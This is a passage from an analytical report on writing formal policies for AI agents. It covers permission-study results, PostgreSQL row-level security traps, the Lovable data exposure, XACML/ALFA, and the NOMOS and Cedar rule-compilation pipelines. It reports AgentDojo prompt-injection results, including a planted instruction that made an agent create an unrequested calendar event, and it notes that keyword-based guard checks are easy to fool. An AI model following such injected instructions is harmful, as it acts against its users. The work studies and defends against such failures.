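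People think about policies in terms of disclosure or harm, while the software that enforces them operates on commands and tool calls. The paper calls this mismatch a semantic gap. Longer lists of commands help only until somebody finds an unlisted command that can leak data.

Some rules, such as "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions", are hard to write for any list of actions because they depend on context. A phone number is harmless on a shop's contact page but may be sensitive in a medical file. A policy language lets an author create a predicate called `sensitive`, but the author still has to define it. Hatfield-Dodds gives an extreme example, a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He objects that biologists don't know what all human DNA does, so nobody could write the definition that such a proof requires.

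Optimists reply that companies rarely need a general definition. They can mark certain folders as sensitive and list the recipients who may see them. Palumbo and colleagues' rule against leaks works this way. It checks whether an email may depend on a source that somebody has labelled, without examining what the email means. Policy writers can also have a machine-learning classifier decide a predicate, though this makes the policy less predictable.

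This reply succeeds for a narrow agent like the shop's, which has a few tools with plain inputs and rules that mostly concern dates, amounts and approvals. For an agent with a web browser and a command line, the reply depends on evidence that the labels closely match what people care about. A customer complaint in an unmarked folder may contain medical details, and a rule based on folder labels would let the agent send it.

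Python has no definition of "harmful" either, so this problem is no reason to prefer code to policies. But it does weaken the comparison between governing agents and writing ordinary software. The programmers of a traditional refund system never had to define harmful actions in general, because they chose every action the system could take.

### When a specification turns into code

A third objection is that precise rules end up as programs. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, argues this about software in general. It criticizes the specification for Symphony, an OpenAI program that coordinates coding agents. OpenAI published the specification and invited people to have a coding agent build the program from it. Gonzalez found that it contained a database layout in prose, an exact formula for the delay between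 retries, and passages of code. She concludes that a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to become code or something very like it. Even with that much detail, when she asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs, and after fixes it still made no progress on a simple test task.

As early as 1979, De Millo and colleagues wrote that algorithms have short, stable specifications, while those of real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves and can change daily. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which used more than 3,000 pay rates, too many to specify in a short document in any notation.

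They also doubted that proofs about programs could earn people's trust. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it and use it in their own work. Nobody would do this with a 20,000-line proof about a billing system. They predicted that no verifier would ever approve a sizeable real program, but verified operating-system kernels and compilers have since disproved this. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, says it makes excellent observations but treats the most naive supporters of verification as if they represented the whole field.

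The argument about trust can even favour policies. Colleagues can read a ten-line refund rule, argue over it and suggest a simpler version. De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs could never get such review. It gets harder as the policy grows, and a policy of several thousand lines may have no more readers than the proofs did.

Optimists can also cite Gonzalez's own example, because Symphony's specification is only one-sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. But one project that didn't work when rebuilt is weak evidence for either side. A stronger reply is that her argument concerns documents meant to specify a whole program. Panchekha, who works on formal specifications for web page layout, points out that most programs have many specifications at different levels and that a single complete one is unusual. The refund policy specifies when money may be paid out and leaves the conversation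 to the model. This reply succeeds against the claim that every useful specification is code.

In a cautionary tale, the programmer Hadlow imagines a company that moves its business rules out of the code and into a rules engine. Some conditions don't fit the engine, so programmers keep having to change the application. The team then stops other work for several months to build a language for writing rules of any complexity. A company in this position has a second programming language to maintain, and only its own staff know how to use it. Python, by contrast, has debuggers, testing libraries and many programmers who already know it.

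Similar pressure on policy languages for agents led AWS to add its notation for earlier events and Palumbo and colleagues to let Datalog rules call outside functions. These functions can hang or crash like any other code.

A language's designers can refuse to let it grow, as Cedar's did when they left out general loops. This keeps policies simple to read and analyse, so the reply succeeds for the language itself. Cedar also comes with a validator and analysis tools, so the complaint about weak tools applies better to languages that companies build for themselves. But any calculation the language can't express still has to be done, so it moves into the application. For the refund rule this is only the subtraction of two dates, but for an airline's fare rules it could be a substantial program. Whether the policies and the application code together are easier to manage than a single program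 depends on how much code is behind the predicates.

### Simple rules that combine badly

The blog post *Rules are not easy* (2019) mocks the hope that business staff can write rules while programmers maintain the engine. It argues that rules are code, that they interact in ways people struggle to anticipate, and that they are harder to write than ordinary code. The rules people use to describe their decisions often contradict each other, and an experienced person decides which matters more in each case. The post offers no measurements, and its claim that rules are harder than code is an opinion, though the claim about interaction is easier to demonstrate.

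Suppose the shop adds two rules to its refund policy. The agent may give store credit for any order from the past year, and customers may exchange unused credit for cash. Both rules are reasonable, but together they let a customer get cash back on an eleven-month-old order, even though the refund rule has a 30-day limit. The agent makes two permitted calls, and no rule contradicts another.

The same thing happens with security. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), an agent needs the internet to answer a question about the weather, but the same access becomes dangerous once the agent has read private files. The paper tests policies for such cases in three forms: logical rules, ordinary code with risk scores and thresholds, and instructions for a language model. All three received the same facts about the tools. When fully specified, all three made every decision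 correctly on 20 test scenarios, some of which included harmful combinations of steps. Performance fell substantially without the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's effects matched its task. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the three forms, but the result fits the sceptics' view that what the rules cover matters more than how people write them.

Optimists reply that functions in ordinary code can interact in more ways than policy rules can, since one function can change data that another depends on, or run in the wrong order. Cedar rules can't change data, their order doesn't matter, and a rule that forbids an action holds whatever the other rules permit. This reply succeeds for interactions within a single decision. But people who maintain hundreds of rules can still forbid something that another department needs, and only evidence can show how much Cedar helps them.

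It can't address the store-credit problem, because each decision is correct and the harm comes from the sequence. The shop can solve the problem by also prohibiting cash payouts for credit that came from an order more than 30 days old. That rule is short in any notation, but it requires a record of where each credit came from, and somebody has to notice the problem before they can write the rule.

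## What file permissions and database policies show about human authors

In research on file permissions, researchers tell people exactly what result they want, then watch them try to produce it with formal rules. This removes what sceptics consider the hard part of a policy, deciding what it should do. If a simple language made the remaining step easy, nearly everyone would succeed, but in one experiment on Windows permissions, participants got two thirds of the tasks wrong.

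### File permissions and conflicting rules

Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS, has one of the smallest permission languages in wide use. Every file has an owner, a group of users, and nine mode bits, which control whether the owner, the group and everyone else can each read, write or execute the file. The mode `rw-r-----` lets the owner read and write the file, lets the group read it, and gives everyone else no access.

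Unix file permissions can surprise people even though they consist of only nine bits, three each for the file's owner, its group and everyone else. When someone opens a file, Unix finds the first of these classes that they belong to and checks only the bits for that class. If a file belongs to the group "accounts" and has the mode `rw----r--`, everyone except the accountants can read it. Whoever set that mode might have assumed that letting everyone else read the file would include the accountants.

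Mode bits also can't let one group read a file and a second group edit it. An access-control list can, because it holds any number of entries, each allowing or denying an action to one user or group. But two entries that apply to the same person can conflict, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, built an experiment around such conflicts. In one task, a music student named Pablo can't download his homework. He belongs to two groups, and the person in charge of permissions has to let him read the file without changing anyone else's access. The obvious step is to add an entry for Pablo himself:

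| Entry for `assignment4.pdf` | Applies to | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Music 101 Students 2008 | Allow reading |
| Existing | Troublemakers | Deny reading |
| New | Pablo | Allow reading |

Pablo still can't read the file, because when entries for the same file conflict, Windows follows the denial, even if the other entry names the user personally. The author could remove Pablo from the Troublemakers group, but this might change his access to other files. Deleting the group's denial would let every other member of the group read the homework. The Windows interface put the combined result three clicks away, so an author who looks only at Pablo's own entry will think the job is done.

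Reeder and colleagues proposed that the more specific entry should win instead. An entry about a user overrides one about a group, and an entry about a file overrides one about its folder. A denial wins only when neither entry is more specific overall. Under this rule, the new entry for Pablo works. Cedar, like Windows, gives priority to denials, so one forbid overrides any number of permits.

### How much of the error came from the interface

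Maxion and Reeder, who designed an alternative Windows permissions interface called Salmon, reported in 2005 that authors have trouble noticing and resolving such conflicts. Reeder and others then developed the Expandable Grid, a table with users along one edge and files along the other. Each cell is green or red depending on whether the entries together allow access, and the author clicks a cell to change the permission. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) reports that the grid "vastly outperformed" the Windows XP interface on a broad range of tasks in a study with 36 participants. But the study did not thoroughly separate the effect of the display from the effect of the rules behind it.

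In the 2009 experiment, Reeder and colleagues recruited 54 students of science, engineering or mathematics who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each participant managed a simulated file server with roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. One third used the Windows interface with the Windows conflict rule, one third used the grid with the same rule, and one third used the grid with the new rule. Six of their tasks involved conflicts. The researchers counted a task as correct only if the participant reached the goal without making unnecessary changes.

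| Task | Windows interface, Windows rule | Grid, Windows rule | Grid, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles keeps his access after joining a group that lacks it | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| Kent loses his access after a demotion | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Lance loses access to a folder after leaving | 0% | 39% | 94% |
| Adria gets the same access as her fellow instructors | 39% | 83% | 61% |
| Jana gets access that a group's denial blocks | 44% | 11% | 89% |
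| Pablo gets access that a group's denial blocks | 39% | 22% | 72% |
| All six | 33.3% | 41.7% | 70.4% |

On these averages, the interface accounts for 8.4 percentage points of improvement and the conflict rule for 28.7. With both changes, participants still failed almost 30% of the tasks.

However, the split depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The new rule gives the right answer without further work in the Charles and Lance tasks, and the Windows rule does so in the Kent and Adria tasks. In the Jana and Pablo tasks, which share one structure, neither rule gives the right answer at first, but the new one makes the error easy to fix. Without those two tasks, the averages are about 29%, 54% and 65%, so the grid contributes about 25 points and the conflict rule only 11. Nobody knows which mixture of tasks is closer to everyday work, and Reeder and colleagues acknowledge having no data on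 how often such tasks occur. They also could not build a version of the Windows interface with the new rule, so they could not test whether the rule would help people who can't see its effects.

The results for Jana suggest that people can see a problem and still fail to fix it. Under the Windows rule, her red cells stayed red when a participant clicked on them, because the group's denial still applied. Only 11% of participants completed this task with the grid, compared with 44% in the ordinary interface. With 18 people in each condition, the difference may partly be chance, but the grid clearly didn't make up for a rule that prevented the obvious fix.

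Kent's task shows a drawback of the new rule. The instructor has demoted Kent from teaching assistant to student. His personal entries let him edit the gradebook, but the students' group has an entry denying that access. Moving him into the group locks him out under the Windows rule, but under the new rule his personal entries take precedence, so he can still change grades unless the author notices those entries and removes them. Half the participants did not do everything this task required. For a shop, a wrongful approval like this would be the more expensive kind of mistake.

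Reeder and colleagues think the risk is slight for many applications if policy authors can see a grid. They point out that a frustrating system also creates risk, because people who can't get the policy they want may choose a looser one. They cite *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008), which compared the policies people wanted for access to an office with those they set up.

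These participants were beginners with about ten minutes of training, and the experimenter told them that entries combine but not exactly how. Professionals who know the conflict rule would probably do better. But many people who write rules for agents will also do so only occasionally, especially if companies give the job to compliance staff. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the conference paper from this research, reports that the conflict rule made a significant difference in five of the six tasks.

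### How row-level security changes a query

File permissions apply to whole files. A database table may hold every customer's orders, and each customer should see only their own. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, handles this with row-level security, which PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains. Suppose the shop gives each customer a database account, and the agent connects with the account of the customer it is serving. Two statements protect the table:

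```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (customer = current_user);
```

The agent then asks for large orders with `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE total > 100`.

1. PostgreSQL finds that row security is on for `orders` and collects the policies that apply to this user and this kind of command.
2. It combines their conditions. Here there is only one, `customer = current_user`.
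3. It evaluates that condition on each row before the query's own condition, except that some functions guaranteed not to leak information may run earlier.
4. It drops every row for which the policy's condition is not true, then applies `total > 100` to the rest.

The result is the same as if the agent had added "and the customer is me" to its query. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes similar mechanisms in Microsoft's SQL Server and in Oracle's database. This method has an advantage over rules about tool calls because it limits the rows however the agent words its query.

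The agent may not notice the limit, though. If it tries to change another customer's existing order, PostgreSQL reports that it updated zero rows and raises no error. The agent can't tell from this whether the order is forbidden or doesn't exist. PostgreSQL's manual warns that backups could similarly omit rows silently, and describes a setting that raises an error instead.

PostgreSQL leaves row security off for a new table, so anyone with ordinary permission to read the table can read all its rows. Once somebody turns it on, ordinary users see no rows unless a policy allows it. Forgetting to turn row security on is therefore more dangerous than forgetting to write a policy. If somebody later turns it off again, the policies remain in the database, where a reviewer can read them, but PostgreSQL ignores them.

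The next trap is in how policies combine. PostgreSQL has permissive policies, of which a row must satisfy at least one, and restrictive policies, all of which it must satisfy. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the permissive conditions and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on the restrictive ones, then

visible(*row*) ⇔ (*P*₁ or *P*₂ or …) and *R*₁ and *R*₂ and …

Suppose the shop wants customers to see only their orders from the past year, so somebody adds a second policy:

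```sql
CREATE POLICY recent_only ON orders
  USING (order_date > current_date - 365);
```

Policies are permissive unless the author specifies otherwise, so PostgreSQL joins the two conditions with "or". Customers can now see all their own orders and everyone else's orders from the past year. Each policy looks correct by itself, and the name `recent_only` suggests a restriction. The author needed to add `AS RESTRICTIVE` to `recent_only`. Cedar makes this mistake less likely because every policy begins with either `permit` or `forbid`.

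The opposite mistake is to write only restrictive policies. Ordinary users then see no rows, because a row must satisfy at least one permissive policy to be visible. PostgreSQL's developers knew that authors could misunderstand the two types. In a 2017 discussion on their mailing list, *Row Level Security Documentation* (Rasheed and Frost), one of them feared that readers would miss a "pretty crucial fact" about permissive and restrictive policies because it came so far down the manual page.

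Row-level security never applies to superusers, who administer the whole database, or to accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. It normally doesn't apply to the table's owner either, unless the owner turns it on with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. A developer who tests a policy from the owner's account will therefore see every row and learn nothing about the policy. If the shop's agent logs in with that account, no policy restricts it, and someone reading the rules would not find this failure of complete mediation.

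Conditions can also go wrong because of timing. In the manual's example, a policy compares each row's secrecy level with the user's clearance, which is stored in another table. Alice, an administrator, lowers Mallory's clearance and writes a new secret into a row in one transaction. If Mallory's query has already started and is waiting for that row, PostgreSQL can check her old clearance but return the new contents, so she reads the secret. The manual lists several remedies, such as locking the clearance table during updates, but all have drawbacks. Although the policy is a single comparison, its author would have to understand database transactions to see the danger.

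### Generated applications with missing policies

In 2025, row-level security failed in many applications at once. The service Lovable builds web applications from plain-English descriptions. Many of them store their data in Supabase, a hosted PostgreSQL service. The visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that Supabase makes public by design. No server in between checks the requests, so row-level policies have to protect the data.

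In March 2025, Palmer and a colleague wrote a script that visited the homepages of 1,645 projects on Lovable's showcase site, captured the requests to outside services, and altered them to try to retrieve all the data (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). They reported 303 inadequately protected endpoints (addresses that accept requests) in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

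The 10.3% figure is rough. It could be too low because the script didn't log in or look beyond homepages, or too high because some tables are meant to be public and Palmer doesn't explain how he excluded them. Three of his six example endpoints are functions that return or refresh keys, which a policy on a table wouldn't necessarily have protected. Palmer also worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. There is little doubt about the basic flaw, though, since he reports that an engineer at another company found it independently and extracted home addresses and personal debts.

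In April, Lovable introduced a security scanner that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a table had a policy, not whether the policy was right. Such a check could miss flaws like the one he found in an application called Linkable. When he retested it in May, row security seemed to work for logged-in users. But when he removed the login information from his request, the database treated him as an anonymous visitor, and he could read everything. He could also insert a record that marked his own order as paid. Palmer's vulnerability notice, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes the general problem as policies that "don't match the business logic".

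Lovable and Palmer disagree about who was at fault. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is marked as disputed because Lovable says each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. Palmer replies that many customers don't understand row-level security and that the platform should have safe defaults. He didn't interview customers, so his claim about what they understand is a hypothesis, but his argument for safe defaults is strong. An AI system wrote much of each application for people who may never have heard of a row-level policy, so the protection of their data depended largely on what the platform set up for them. Lovable has since taken on a security firm, Aikido, to bring automated attack tests to its platform, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Such tests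 could detect wrong policies as well as missing ones.

### XACML and ALFA

XACML, short for eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard from the industry body OASIS. Its designers wanted one language for all of a large company's permissions, and they based it on XML, a format in which every piece of data sits between labelled tags. Software reads XML easily, but people find it tedious to write. To specify that a rule applies to managers, an XACML author writes something like this, even with the long identifiers shortened:

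```xml
<AnyOf><AllOf>
  <Match MatchId="...:string-equal">
    <AttributeValue DataType="...#string">manager</AttributeValue>
    <AttributeDesignator
      Category="...:access-subject"
      AttributeId="...:role"
      DataType="...#string"
      MustBePresent="false"/>
  </Match>
</AllOf></AnyOf>
```

In ALFA, the Abbreviated Language for Authorization, the same condition is `user.role == "manager"`. The software company Axiomatics designed ALFA and offered it to OASIS in 2014, announcing in *New XACML profile* that it "simplifies XACML policy authoring". The policy author declares identifiers and data types once, separately from the conditions, and a program translates the short text into XACML.

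ALFA leaves the meaning of the rules unchanged, and that meaning can itself be hard to work out. An XACML policy can return four results: permit, deny, "not applicable" when no rule matches, and "indeterminate" when something prevents a decision. Each policy also names a combining algorithm, which resolves conflicts among its rules. Suppose one rule permits Pablo to read a file and a later one denies it. He can read the file under the permit-overrides algorithm but not under deny-overrides. He can also read it under first-applicable, but only because the permit rule comes first. Policies can contain other policies with different algorithms, and companies can define their own algorithms, so a reader who understands every rule can still predict the wrong decision.

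A policy in a shorter notation can still mislead its readers. In an example from webfarmr.eu's *Abbreviated Language For Authorization (ALFA)*, the name `managersViewRecords` and the opening comment both suggest that managers can view records. But the policy's only rule also requires that the document still be a draft and that the manager own it. If a manager asks to view a colleague's finished report, the result is "not applicable", and the surrounding software has to decide whether that means refusal. Anyone can find the extra conditions by reading to the end, which is an improvement on XML, but a person who searches a long list of policies by name would be misled.

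If the file-permission results carry over, ALFA improved the part that corresponds to the interface and left the conflict rules unchanged. Nobody seems to have tested whether people make fewer mistakes in ALFA than in XACML, so the case for ALFA rests on its promoters' claims and on its being obviously much shorter. Some of those promoters later submitted a proposal for a simpler successor, *ALFA 2.0* (Brossard, Clymer and Dimitrakos, 2024), to the IETF, which sets internet standards. A later text of the draft, *alfa-authz* (2024), attributes "unnecessary complications" in ALFA's grammar to the aim of translating to XACML and back without loss. The proposal on the IETF's site has since expired.

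OASIS's draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) instead separates XACML's model from its notation, so that authors could write the same policy in a lighter format than XML, such as JSON. The draft keeps the four results and the choice of combining algorithms.

### The missing comparison with code

None of these studies had people write the same rule in ordinary code, so they can't show whether policies are easier to write than code. A programmer who writes Pablo's permission in Python also has to decide whether the group's denial overrides his personal entry, perhaps just by putting one `if` before another. There is no reason to expect that the students in Reeder and colleagues' experiment would have done better in Python.

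The Lovable case doesn't settle it either. A conventional application would have had server code between the browser and the database, and a programmer could have forgotten a check there too. The missing policies were at least easy to look for, because row security is a setting on each table and a scanner can list the tables that lack it. Finding a missing check in a program is much harder. Such a scan detects only missing policies, so it wouldn't have caught the faulty rules at Linkable.

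Policy languages also let designers fix a source of error for everyone. Changing one conflict rule raised success from 41.7% to 70.4% with the same grid and the same kind of user. In ordinary code, each team settles conflicts in its own way, so no outside designer can improve them all. But a designer has to change the rule early, because if Microsoft adopted the new one for existing computers, people like Kent could regain access to files that a group's denial had closed to them, without anyone editing an entry.

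Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving one group of programmers Cedar and another Python, asking both to implement the shop's refund rules, and counting wrongful approvals separately from wrongful refusals. They would also have to bring the participants back months later to change the rules. Reeder and colleagues could not reproduce this in their laboratory, where each task took a few minutes and participants never had to remember why someone had denied access to the Troublemakers.

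## Turning written rules into formal policies

Most companies have their rules in prose, in staff manuals, compliance documents and agents' prompts. To use a policy engine, somebody has to turn this prose into formal rules, and the experiments on file permissions suggest that people make many mistakes when they write such rules by hand. A language model can now write the formal rules for about a dollar. How much work this saves depends on how often the model gets the rules wrong, and on how much people still have to do before and after the model writes them.

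The most detailed measurements come from Yu and colleagues at the company Corners. Their system, NOMOS, has a compiler that translates a policy document into rules and an engine that enforces them. Their preprint lists every rule the engine enforced, so outsiders can inspect the translations, but they can't repeat them because Corners hasn't released the compiler.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

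A rule in NOMOS has five parts:

*r* = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The clause is a sentence copied from the policy document so that an auditor can compare it with the rule. The tools are the ones the rule guards. The type is either a prohibition, which blocks those tools while the predicate is true, or a precondition, which blocks them until the predicate is true. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, much as permits and forbids behave in Cedar. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for confirmations and approvals.

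It works in four passes:

1. It splits the document into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. A language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules. It can only complete the form "block when ⟨condition⟩", with a condition from a fixed list. It reads the whole document five times, because its answers vary.
3. Ordinary code compares each candidate with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't work. It then drops any rule that lacks a majority among the five readings.
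4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. In an earlier version, the model could write rules freely, and some were inverted, blocking what the policy permitted. Yu and colleagues report that the fixed form ended this problem. The fixed form also handles sentences that grant permission. For example, the airline policy in τ²-bench lists the grounds on which a customer may cancel, such as having booked within the past 24 hours, and the compiler turns the list into a rule that prohibits cancelling unless at least one applies.

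A simpler example is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The model chose the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` and the tool `update_reservation_flights`. The third pass confirmed that both exist and that the tool takes the reservation number the predicate needs. The rule passed every check and went into use.

### "Authenticate the user first"

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the user is authenticated. But an agent can authenticate a user only with one of two lookup tools, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` or `find_user_id_by_email`. The rule blocks both, so every retail conversation would have failed at the first step.

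A new employee would understand the sentence correctly without being told about the exception. An engine applies the rule exactly as written, so the compiler has to find the problem first. It uses a table called Enable, which lists the tools that can satisfy each predicate. If a candidate has the predicate *p* and guards the set of tools *T*, the compiler replaces *T* with

*T*′ = *T* \ Enable[*p*]

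which is *T* without the tools that satisfy *p*. The repaired rule guards ten retail tools and leaves the two lookups free.

The other checks are about as simple. A second table, Reads, lists the inputs that each predicate inspects, so the compiler can tell whether a guarded tool has them. Together the checks found these defects:

| Defect | Airline | Retail | Effect if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
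| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | The agent can never proceed |
| The rule requires confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 | The customer must approve a flight-status check |
| The predicate needs an input that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | The engine can't evaluate the rule properly |
| No available tool can satisfy the predicate | 5 | 0 | The guarded tools stay blocked |
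| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 | A rule about compensation also restricts bookings |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 | |

The candidates come from five readings of the same document, so one misread sentence can count five times in these totals. For example, five of the eight airline candidates with a missing input tied the same insurance clause to the same wrong tool. After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped minority proposals, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for the retailer.

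For a better measure, Yu and colleagues tested what the company would have deployed without the checks. They drew a fresh set of candidates and ran the third pass with every check switched off. In that run, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could not work. With the checks on, every rule could work, partly because the test for whether a rule can work covers much the same faults as the checks.

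The checks are still needed with a more capable model. When Yu and colleagues used a leading commercial model for the second pass, 6 of its 91 airline candidates needed an input that the tool lacked. The model also wrote a rule requiring authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could be used. None of those tools authenticates anyone, so the engine would have refused every call.

The checks miss some deadlocks because they examine each rule separately. Two rules can deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and their system loaded it without an error or warning.

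Still, a restricted format has an advantage over ordinary code: a NOMOS rule is a small record, so a program can check it in milliseconds by comparing names. Yu and colleagues contrast this with a system by Zwerdling and others in which a language model writes guard code for each tool and rewrites the code until it passes a set of tests. A programmer could get the same advantage in Python by limiting every check to one predicate and a list of tools, but that would amount to a small policy language.

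### What the compiled rules achieved

Among record-changing calls that went through, the compiled rules cut the share that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Under the more lenient reading of the confirmation clause, it fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail. The agent ran on a small model. A stronger one would probably break fewer rules unaided, so the reduction would be smaller.

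An engine can lower such a rate by stopping the agent from doing much. With the rules in force, the airline agent changed records 116 times instead of 353, and the engine refused 226 attempts. Customers didn't lose out overall, because a forbidden change in this benchmark usually leaves the database wrong and fails the task anyway. The agent's success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which is within the noise. Its chance of succeeding three times out of three rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, a larger change than noise would explain. In retail, success on a single attempt fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, also within the noise.

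Legitimate work suffered more on AgentDojo, which has no written policies. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four sets of tasks, then compiled these policies.

| Tasks | Attack success without rules | With rules | Utility without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
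| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The utility figures are for runs without an attack. The losses in banking and travel are within the noise, but those in the other two are not. On Slack, the rules let the agent write only to people, channels and web addresses the user has named, and similarly restrict which pages it can fetch. If the user asks for a summary of the article Bob posted, the agent has to fetch a link the user never mentioned. An attacker's link reaches the agent in the same way, so a rule based only on whether the user named the link blocks both.

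Part of the utility loss on Slack comes from an automatic repair. The model had tied a predicate that reads an input named `recipient` to Slack tools without such an input, so the rule never blocked anything. The same thing happened with the travel tasks' email tool, whose input is named `recipients`. The compiler now finds these mismatches and substitutes a broader predicate that reads any kind of target, so the repaired rule forbids more than its source sentence does. On Slack, the repair cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut utility from 57.1% to 14.3%.

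### What people still prepare

The compiler can only choose among predicates that people have defined. People at Corners prepared 34 for the three τ²-bench companies. Each predicate needs a function that determines from facts whether it holds, and entries in the Enable and Reads tables. They wrote six more for AgentDojo. At first, the compiler gave the model only the four intended for banking, none of which could express where a web address came from. Under the resulting rules, 18.1% of attacks on Slack still succeeded.

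The functions can be much cruder than their names suggest. One banking rule uses the predicate `action_requested_by_user` to block any change the account holder didn't ask for. The predicate's function accepts a payment if the user named the recipient or has paid them before, and accepts most other changes if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay". In the travel tasks, a user asked the agent to send an email, and a planted instruction got it to also create a calendar event. The engine allowed the event because the user had asked for some change, though not this one.

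Someone also has to write the prose policy and may have to revise it. The first banking policy required a separate confirmation before each change. AgentDojo's users give one instruction and never reply, so the clause blocked legitimate work. Yu and colleagues replaced it, using only runs without attacks, and measured all their banking results with the new version. A company would do the same after a trial, but the reported 70.8% utility in banking therefore doesn't come from a fresh test.

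Translating the airline policy took 40 calls to a language model, which cost $1.02 with the commercial model and only electricity and hardware with a local one. The agent did about as well under the compiled rules as under 16 rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand. The model therefore removes most of the work of connecting sentences to predicates, but people still have to define the predicates, and nobody has published how many hours that took. A team that wrote its checks in Python would need the same functions. The model therefore saves the most work for a company with many rules about the same few facts, because the company can define "verified customer" once and use it in every rule.

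### Translating instructions into Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a richer language, Cedar. Their pipeline generates a Cedar schema from the descriptions of an agent's tools. A language model then reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents, and writes Cedar policies. Cedar's own checking software looks for conflicts between rules as well as the errors that the validator catches, and a second language model judges whether the policies match the prose. The first model revises its policies in response to both.

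The three work at Sondera, a company that sells this kind of translation. The company announced in a press release (Sondera, 2026) that the pipeline had formalised more of an 88-rule policy than earlier work, which hand-coded 23 of the rules, and that the results "blocked every adversarial unsafe write attempt (99 of 99)". The paper only partly supports both claims.

The policy is for MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and others had a language model draft one, expanded it to 88 rules, and wrote checks by hand for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues never state how many of the 88 their own policies cover. Their appendix contains 39 prohibitions. Nineteen cite the policy document as their source, referring to 17 of its numbered clauses. In a separate step, a language model transcribed the other 20 from restrictions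 in the code of Hong and others' server. A clause may contain several of the 88 rules, so the 17 clauses and 23 rules are not directly comparable, but the printed policies don't establish that the pipeline covered more rules than the handwritten checks did. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no Cedar rules, because they concern what the agent says and how it reasons.

The 99 in the second claim are runs in which someone tried to manipulate the agent and the agent attempted at least one change to a record. Mondl and colleagues didn't separately judge whether each attempt was unsafe. The Cedar policies blocked something in all 99 runs, but so would a policy that refused every change. The Cedar policies also blocked something in 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that contained a change.

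Some of the ordinary refusals were probably right. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the user's confirmation before a change. A live agent could have asked for confirmation and tried again, but this was impossible in the recorded runs that Mondl and colleagues replayed. They also didn't measure utility. Sondera also claims its simulations confirm that legitimate work is still permitted, but the paper reports no such test.

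The printed policies are also valuable because their comments explain how each sentence became a condition. The clause "retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 results at a time. That limit may be safe, but it doesn't appear in the policy document, and no hospital chose it. According to the comments, 50 seemed safe because legitimate requests in the recorded runs seldom exceeded ten results.

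Another clause allows an agent to mark an order "stat", meaning immediate, only if the user asked for urgency. The function that checks this searches the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "urgent". A plain word search would also accept "this isn't urgent". One of the rules copied from the server then requires any stated priority to be "stat". According to the comments, this rule isn't in the policy document and only reproduces the earlier server's behaviour. Together, the two rules block every order with a routine priority and every "stat" order for which the user didn't ask for urgency. Cedar's checks find no contradiction, because a "stat" order satisfies both rules when the user did ask for urgency.

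In a third example, which resembles the authentication rule in NOMOS, a clause requires the agent to stop and report when a tool returns an error. The Cedar version bans all tool calls while the latest result is an error. The code that clears this condition is outside the policy. If only a successful call clears it, one error blocks all tool calls for the rest of the session.

### Why checks on form can't settle meaning

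The third pass of NOMOS can be written as a function:

check(rule, tool descriptions, tables) → {accept, repair, reject}

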